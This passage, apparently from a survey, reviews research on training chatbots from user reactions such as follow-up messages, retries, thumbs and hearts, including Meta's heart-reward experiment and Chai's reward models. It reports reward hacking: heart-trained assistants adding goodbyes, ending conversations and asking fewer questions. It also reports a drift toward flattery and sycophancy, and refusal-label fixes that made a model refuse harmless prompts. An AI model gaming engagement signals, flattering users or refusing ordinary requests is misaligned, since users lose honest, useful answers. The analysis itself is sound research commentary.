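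These rules may leave thumbs data with too few sensitive conversations, because someone who has just discussed an illness or a client's contract has a good reason not to press the button. None of these studies measured the effect. Anthropic also removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but unless some other identifier remains, it would rule out corrections that need several ratings from the same person, such as adjusting for a strict rater or detecting a malicious one.

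The policies permit companies to train on rated conversations but don't specify how much they do. The models in these logs may therefore have been trained on earlier thumbs ratings, and the logs are not enough to determine what difference that made. Claude's positivity rate rose by eight points in a year. Training on thumbs ratings could have contributed, but so could other improvements to the models or a change in who was rating. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, one with the ratings and one without, and give them to comparable users at the same time.

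## Training on what users say and do next

Users often reply to a chatbot's answer but seldom rate it with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The reply may correct the answer, repeat the question or thank the chatbot, and researchers have used such replies to label the answer. This gives developers far more data than the buttons do. But a model or a rule has to infer the quality of the answer from each reply, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting labels are good enough to train on.

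### From a follow-up message to a label

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that cooked rice keeps in the freezer for about a month. The user replies that the chatbot forgot to say the rice must cool quickly first, and asks for a curry to go with the rice. Turning this reply into training data takes four steps.

1. **Detect the feedback.** A language model reads the conversation and copies out the words that comment on the previous answer. Here it should copy the remark about cooling and leave out the curry. Simple rules like those in UXBench can catch a repeated question, but not a correction like this one.
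2. **Classify it.** This remark points out an error and supplies the correction. "That's wrong" would be a complaint without a correction, "Does it matter how I cool it?" a request for clarification, "Can I freeze boiled rice?" a rephrasing, and "Great, thanks" praise.
3. **Assign credit.** Developers usually attach the label to the response just before the message, although the user may have an earlier one in mind. Some methods also work out which words in the response were at fault.
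4. **Train.** The developer can label the answer "bad" and use it for a pointwise classifier or KTO. Alternatively, a model can rewrite the answer with the missing advice, which gives a preference pair.

A correction from one user may not suit others, so *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts each part of a message by its relation to the original question. The model learns a requirement as default behaviour if every good answer must meet it, as with the advice on cooling. An optional wish, such as temperatures in Fahrenheit, trains a second component that decides case by case whether the wish applies. The curry is a new request, so the model learns nothing from it.

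All this assumes that people give feedback to get a better next answer. *UPSHIFT* (2026) explicitly assumes that, on average, users expect to like the next answer more than the last. This need not hold in every conversation, because the follow-up may simply move the task forward or the user's goals may change.

Automatic detection of feedback is unreliable. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) marked 101 pieces of feedback by hand in 300 conversations. Mixtral, an open language model, marked 134 passages in the same conversations, but only 58 were correct, a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Mixtral almost never confused praise with criticism, and many of its false alarms were debatable.

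Researchers also disagree about how common feedback is, even within WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found clear feedback in 18%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model, and its figures imply about 45% if repeated requests count. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, people read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-ups. Those conversations were longer than average, but language models also miss a lot of feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of what people had marked.

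### Length, mood and continuation

A cruder approach labels each chatbot message by simple properties of the user's next message, without interpreting what the user says. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) did this for 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to the public. The properties included whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 5 or 20 words, and whether a classifier detected positive sentiment or joy in it. For each property, they trained a pointwise classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared these picks with the ordinary model's replies, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to check for unwanted behaviour.

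| Signal used to pick the reply | New reply preferred | Ordinary reply preferred | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | 32.0% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes 20 words or more | 43.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes 5 words or more | 36.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | 38.0% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
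| Joy, 5 words or more | 36.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Of the signals in the table, only long messages and joy produced a clear gain in preference (p < 0.05). Choosing replies that would keep the user writing brought no gain and produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest controversial replies may provoke people into answering. Choosing for joy halved the share of controversial replies, though this could also mean the chatbot avoids serious subjects. Choosing replies by any of the signals also made the chatbot ask for information more often, sometimes off topic.

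The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per row. If so, all the differences in unfriendliness are within the margin of error, and the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is borderline statistically significant.

Pang and colleagues also tried labels based on more of the later conversation, such as how many more messages the user wrote. Their classifiers predicted these labels with less than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the team dropped the labels. A single reply apparently has too little influence on the rest of a conversation for such labels to be very informative about that reply.

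### Praise and complaints from public conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied their extraction method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 models. They obtained 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. They find this unsurprising, since correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings no practical benefit.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 8,448 examples with positive feedback. GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model 78% of the time. But the original model had not been trained to chat, and GPT-4 preferred a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations 75% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from training on conversations of any kind, and choosing those with positive feedback added only about three points. Adding negative feedback through KTO raised the figure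 to 79%. Human judges compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so only automatic judges measured its small advantage over training on random conversations.

Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users tried to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

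### A reward model trained on levels of satisfaction

Peng and colleagues used feedback to train a general reward model without preference pairs. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They discarded most neutral cases, which left 186,000 labelled responses.

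Explicit praise made up only about 1% of follow-ups, so the team had to find positive labels elsewhere. They counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement, and they relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns. In a check of 20 relabelled cases, 90% looked right. Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. If the user asks how quickly the rice has to cool, Peng and colleagues might treat the question as interest, while under the 2024 taxonomy it might be classed as a mild complaint that the answer was incomplete.

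The four remaining levels have an order, with rejection at 1 and explicit satisfaction at 4. Ordinal regression uses this order without assuming that the steps are equally large. For $k = 1, 2, 3$, the reward model estimates the probability $p_k$ that the label is above level $k$. Let $s_k$ be 1 if it is and 0 if not. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[s_k \log p_k + (1-s_k)\log(1-p_k)\big],$$

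and the score for a response is the expected level,

$$R = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3.$$

Suppose the model gives the rice answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being above levels 1, 2 and 3. The answer's score is then 2.6. The user's correction puts the true label at level 2, so the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.4 - \log 0.9 = 1.13$. An outright rejection would have raised the loss to 3.32, because the model gave a probability of 0.9 that the label was above 1. With only two levels, the loss would have one term and would be the binary cross-entropy used for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

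The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters this way. The table compares the larger one, WILDREWARD-8B, with eight reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, mostly trained on preference pairs.

| Benchmark | WILDREWARD-8B | Range of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 70.5–92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 71.5–80.0% |
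| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WILDREWARD-8B did best on correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style. Peng and colleagues think users often complain about long, wrong answers, which would teach the model this skill. But the other models used older base models, so some of the advantage may come from WILDREWARD-8B's base model, Qwen3. WILDREWARD-8B was only average at predicting which of two answers people prefer, although it had learned from people's reactions.

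A few wrong labels had a large effect. When a chatbot properly refuses a harmful request, the user often complains, and the pipeline would then label the refusal as bad. The team had gpt-oss-120b find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts that call for an answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

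A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The team treated the gap between two responses' scores as confidence, fitted a curve to turn gaps into probabilities, and measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy. This difference was 2.76% for WILDREWARD and 8.81% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. WILDREWARD was also better at separating well-received from badly received answers across different prompts. Preference pairs leave this comparison undetermined. However, the test labels came from much the same pipeline as the training labels, which favoured WILDREWARD.

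The team used WILDREWARD to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. In online DPO, the model being trained writes eight new responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest form a pair. This raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with ArmoRM as the reward model. With four responses per prompt, all written before training, the average reached only 58.6.

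### Using the content of a complaint

A label of "bad" discards what the user said was wrong. Jin and colleagues kept that information by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite each criticised answer based on the user's follow-up. They paired each rewrite with the original, added a summary of the user's past preferences, and trained the same Llama model with DPO. OpenAI's o3 read each test user's earlier conversations and compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

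| Model | Wins over ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the users' words. They added nearly six points when the judge knew the user's history, but almost nothing on the two general benchmarks. This makes sense if much of the feedback expresses personal taste.

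The method also depended on a conventional reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original and to help filter out low-quality data. Training added 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the general benchmarks with filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Jin and colleagues conclude that raw conversations are noisy and need quality control.

They may have introduced some of this noise themselves. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its answers in WildChat with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A complaint about missing statistics may therefore follow an answer that the user never saw and that includes statistics.

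Both this study and WILDREWARD found that, with the amount of data held constant, feedback from many users gave better results than feedback from a few. Jin and colleagues compared 1,268 users with 10, while Peng and colleagues compared datasets that differed tenfold in the number of users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the classification and the rewriting. After the user's next message $o$ arrives, they show it to the same model as a hint and ask how likely each token of the original answer would have been. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

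$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. In one of their examples, a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and gets a full sentence. The user complains, and with that complaint as a hint, the extra words become less likely. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its signal is $\log 0.2 = -1.6$, and training makes the word rarer. The signal can thus assign blame to single words, and a change of subject should leave most words unaffected.

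The team trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 exchanges from a curated part of WildChat. AlpacaEval scores rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points, and scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Knowledge scores hardly changed. The smallest model lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding.

The paper mathematically links this signal to the user's satisfaction, but only under idealised assumptions about users and the model. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is false and the model tends to give in, the hint would make the correct words less likely. The method could then make the model sycophantic, and these benchmarks mostly would not detect it.

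### The dispute over noise

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* cast doubt on whether the content of complaints helps at all. The researchers took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view. They also had it answer 20,000 randomly chosen prompts. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set and had GPT-4 score the results on MTBench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. These are the results with WildChat data:

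| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with praise or complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

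Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions. On the harder WildBench questions, it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The paper suggests that WildBench prompts already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow such instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback does help, but model judges don't detect the improvement. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. One set of answers came with real user complaints. For the other set, a model planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and wrote matching complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision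 had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without access to the complaint. The table's last column covers cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 54% |
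| Planted errors, Gemini | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen | 43% | 78% | 81% |

In the remaining cases, the judge preferred the unfixed answer or declared a tie. Where the errors were planted, this is good evidence that the judge can't recognize some fixes. Judges did worse on errors that a similar model could not fix by itself, probably because a model that can't find an error also can't tell when it has been fixed. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seemed to prefer those changes.

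The evidence from real complaints is much weaker. When a person checked the "fixed" verdicts, agreement was high for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but low for real complaints (0.24). Both the 89% and the 34% depend on those verdicts. If Gemini labels an answer fixed in one test but picks the other answer in the next, either verdict could be wrong. The first test also measures whether a revision addressed the complaint, which does not always improve the answer, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to the complaint. The team did not have people label the pairwise comparisons because the task proved too difficult.

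Even if the fix rates are right, a repair that suits one conversation may be wrong for other prompts, and training on it affects those too. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is a good second answer, but a model trained to give it at once will annoy most people who ask for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who use this example, had a model remove feedback that would not apply to everyone with the same question, which was about half of it. The training experiments with MTBench and WildBench had no such filter.

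The two results are compatible because feedback can help fix the answer it refers to and still be a poor guide to answering the original question. Bias in the judges may hide some real gains from training, but it doesn't as easily explain why Mistral's WildBench score was 20 points lower with the complaints than without them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but have not tested this. Jin and colleagues come closest to a test, since they filtered their data and trained with and without the users' words. But their ten human judges compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so those comparisons can't show whether the users' words helped.

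### Learning every night from users' reactions

A misread reaction may do more damage when a model keeps learning without supervision. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model that shopped for simulated customers in WebShop, an artificial online store. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, the score rose at first and then fell by more than half.

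Kongsilp then used a separate classifier that took only the customer's request and reaction as input. Its first version learned mostly from WILDREWARD's satisfaction labels. On held-out reactions from that dataset, 94% of its ratings were on the correct side of the satisfaction scale, but it scored warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise. A second version, which learned from more varied reactions, made the same mistake. When customers were often polite about failures, three of the five runs using the second version fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night. Each of those three runs had trained on one to three failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the model before giving up.

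The third version first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict on the result. It wrongly counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single farewell. By day 60 the other four had also dropped, to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was so rare that they got about two lessons a day, while the model that learned from true outcomes got about 20. Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

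The scale of the damage may be specific to this setup. The models mainly learned to complete a purchase, and a collapsed model stopped buying. One bad lesson could also make up most of a night's training, whereas training a large chatbot would average over feedback from thousands of users.

A more general problem appeared in a customer-service test, where the simulated customers could not see the database that recorded their bookings and orders. They often thanked the agent after it had failed, so 80% of the conversations that the classifier accepted were failures. Training on customers' reactions reduced the share of test tasks that a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the mistaken thanks explain only part of the fall. The difference was much larger on airline tasks, which both versions had practised.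 The version trained on true outcomes solved 35% of them, and the version trained on reactions solved 2%. A better classifier could not have prevented this, because the customers' thanks were sincere.

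## Reward models trained on user reactions in live products

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Unlike usage logs alone, it can measure how a reward model trained on reactions changes that behaviour. Chai, an app for talking to invented characters, published a series of such tests in 2023 and used reactions only to filter replies. Meta published one test in 2025 for its general assistant, whose team trained directly on reactions. In 2026 it published a series for its character chatbots, whose team tried several kinds of reaction and gave them a minor role.

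### Filtering replies at Chai

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The chatbot wrote four replies to every message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. They did not train the chatbot itself on users' reactions.

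The reward model was a pointwise classifier built on GPT-2, a much smaller language model. The team tried three kinds of label:

- **Continuation:** a reply counted as good if the user went on to send at least one more message, or two in later tests.
- **Retry:** a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply counted as good if the user gave it at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.

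Users of the Chai app retried replies far more often than users of other products gave thumbs or hearts. According to a blog post by Chai Research, the app served over 70 million replies a day, and users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. At a 20% retry rate, each reply provides 0.16 units of Fisher information about the log-odds of a retry. That is about two thirds as much as a comparison between two evenly matched replies provides, and 160 times as much as a reply provides about a reaction that occurs once in a thousand replies.

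In the main experiment, new users spent 30 days with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows each group's change relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

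Training the reward model to predict continuation produced the longest conversations, but training it to predict retries brought more people back. The reported errors on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, so the retry label's lead over the continuation label is probably real, but the combined label's lead over the retry label may be chance. Retention is also stronger evidence than conversation length, because no reward model was trained on it. Conversation length measures almost the same thing as the continuation label, so the 23.6% mainly confirms that the classifier had learned its task.

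A retry may be a better label than continued conversation because it applies to one particular reply, whereas people keep talking for many reasons. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot replies that were likely to keep users writing, the replies were more controversial and people did not prefer them to the usual ones. But a retry does not always mean that the reply was bad. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, a report from MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, notes that users retry mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get the moment right.

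Most of Chai's other tests tracked users for only 12 hours and measured conversation length. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51%, and one trained on the retry label by 21%. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, but none of its tables shows an increase that large. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations another 14% longer, but generating more replies costs more and can slow the chatbot down. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a delay of two seconds by 6%.

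Star ratings were less useful, since 84% of them were the full four stars. A reward model that predicted at least three stars lengthened conversations by 10%, and one that predicted at least two stars lengthened them by 9%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones. This is consistent with results from the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, whose classifier recognised bad replies much more easily than excellent ones.

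Chai Research also tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding up their scores, but this worked no better than one model trained on a joint label. The company still lists reward models and rejection sampling among its methods on its *Applied Research* page. But the 2023 paper measures only how much people used the app. It does not describe how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so users may have returned because the characters became more interesting, more flattering or harder to leave.

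### Training Meta AI on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. They worked on Meta AI, a general assistant whose users can press and hold a message to attach a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages.

The team chose hearts after comparing how three reactions related to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A logistic regression controlled for how much people used the assistant on that first day. The odds of retention were 8% higher when the share of a user's messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

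This link is a weak reason to train on hearts. People who already like the assistant are probably more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so getting more hearts may not make more people stay. The link is also tiny at realistic heart rates. A rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. The largest increase the team later achieved was 0.028 points, which corresponds to 0.02% higher odds of retention in this regression.

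To train the reward model, the team collected a million messages and raised the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%, which shifts the predicted log-odds but not the ranking. They labeled every message without a heart 0. They built the classifier on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave it up to ten turns of the conversation as input, and trained it with binary cross-entropy.

On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it would score a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. It may do this partly by recognising topics, because hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the assistant. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

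The reward model also scored valid refusals too low, because users seldom send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. The team tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In a side experiment, the team checked whether labels on single responses can teach a model to rank two responses to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The resulting classifier was about 3% less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model trained on whole pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. Because the labels still came from people who had seen both responses, the experiment tests the effect of losing the pairing but not the effect of noise in real user reactions.

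### How well the score predicted live hearts

Before using the classifier for training, Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared its average classifier score with the change in the rate of heart reactions measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. The team found similar results for several other signals, but warned that retention and other long-term outcomes are much harder to predict.

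The ten versions had not trained on hearts, so training had not pushed them towards the classifier's mistakes. The two versions that later trained on hearts are a harder test of the classifier. Their average classifier scores were 18% and 33% above the baseline, and their live heart rates were 10% and 28% above it. Both predictions are within the margin of error of the live results, so the classifier still predicted hearts fairly well.

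Classifier errors therefore only partly explain what went wrong in training. The classifier had learned which features of an answer lead users to react with a heart, and some of those features don't make the answer better.

### What changed when hearts became a reward

The assistant was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each prompt, it wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training made that response more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Training used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, users sent at least a million prompts to each version.

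| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%, and for the smaller weight it runs from 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. A corrected interval for the smaller weight might include zero.

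Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of the helpfulness model's Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. The score differences are 0.07 and 0.25. For two responses to the same prompt, gaps of that size correspond to a predicted preference for the baseline's response 52% and 56% of the time, respectively. That is a modest loss on average, but the losses on some prompts may be larger.

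According to the paper's summary, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But the version with the 28% rise also had the larger loss of helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules more often than the baseline. The safety difference may be due to chance, and readers can't rule this out because the paper does not give the number of test prompts.

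The most visible change was a cheerier tone with more exclamation marks, but responses did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The assistant also began to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

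People often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This explains the extra goodbyes, but they account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If they attracted hearts at the same doubled rate, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from the warmer tone and other changes that are harder to count.

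The team saw visible reward hacking only at the larger weight, but this depends on what counts as visible, since "bye" had nearly tripled in frequency at the smaller weight too. Users who value warmth may also have preferred the new tone, so part of the change may have been a real improvement for them, but the increase in hearts can't show which part.

### Why reactions became a secondary signal

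Nie and colleagues had more user signals to choose from for Meta's character chatbots, and trained classifiers for five: whether the user continued the conversation, gave a heart, gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down or wrote feedback. But the main reward came from paid annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The team could control the quality and mix of these comparisons, for example by removing pairs in which one reply was much longer or had many more emoji. The user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

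Annotators' comparisons also had problems. In one test, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model's accuracy in predicting the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator stayed near 60% during training. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%.

The comparisons also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was 61% accurate on comparisons from live chats in its latest batch. On the next three batches, which ran to the end of December, it was 50% to 51% accurate, no better than guessing.

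In a small study, the models that predicted continuing and thumbs up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which chatbot versions were better. The team still found them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the clarifying question and rate the final answer | To favour long answers over clarifying questions |
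| Ending | Press thumbs up while saying thanks or good night | To favour flattery |
| Topic ratios | Give thumbs up and down in different proportions in, say, romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the topic |
| Earlier mood | React partly to how the conversation has gone so far | To score the mood of earlier turns instead of the last reply |

Nie and colleagues compare the ending bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The heart experiment on Meta AI is independent evidence for the first two biases, because training on hearts produced fewer follow-up questions and more goodbyes.

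The last two biases depend mainly on what came before the reply, so they largely cancel when a developer ranks several replies to the same conversation. The first two concern the reply itself and remain however the developer compares candidates. Continuation has the opposite ending bias from thumbs up, because the last message of a conversation always counts as a failure. Meta used the two signals together, which may offset some of the error, but it did not test this separately.

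### The failure of version 12

Between August 2024 and March 2025, Nie and colleagues released eight versions after the public launch and tested each for seven days against the current one. They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which people in a group used the product. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all.

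The table also shows how often the annotators' reward model rated the new version's replies above its predecessor's. The team calculated this win rate on prompts from public users and on prompts from internal testers.

| Version | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
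| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on public prompts but the worst live result, with depth falling by just more than the margin of error. The team attributes the poor live result to reinforcement learning pushing the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and to the chatbot overfitting to the public traffic on which the reward model had trained.

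This failure cannot be blamed on thumbs alone, because the win rates come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for keeping the reaction models out of reinforcement learning, but do not say whether those models contributed to its reward. The case is better evidence that any learned reward, including one based on paid comparisons, can fail under strong optimisation.

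The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for 60%. Its own results support this limit poorly, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful. Version 14 came after the team adopted the rule. The gap between the win rates on public and internal prompts looks like a better warning, because only version 12 won on public prompts while clearly losing on internal ones. With one failure among eight versions, neither rule has been tested much.

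According to the report, version 12 also had a style problem, including aggressive use of emoji. But the report's table shows emoji in 16.7% of its replies, a smaller share than in most earlier versions. A separate experiment showed that such habits are hard to trace to the reward. The team hid all emoji from the reward model, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

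After version 12, the team used the models for thumbs up and continuation only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. Later versions did well, but each differed from the last in several ways, so their results do not measure what these scores contributed. For example, adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as version 9 gained in total. No published A/B test isolates the effect of the reaction models.

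### Company reports from 2026

MiniMax also had poor results from training directly on user reactions. When its developers used likes, dislikes, conversation length or session time, the role-play model either overfitted to extreme material such as clickbait or converged on bland, average replies. The company now has a large team of annotators stand in for users by using the chatbot in the live product.

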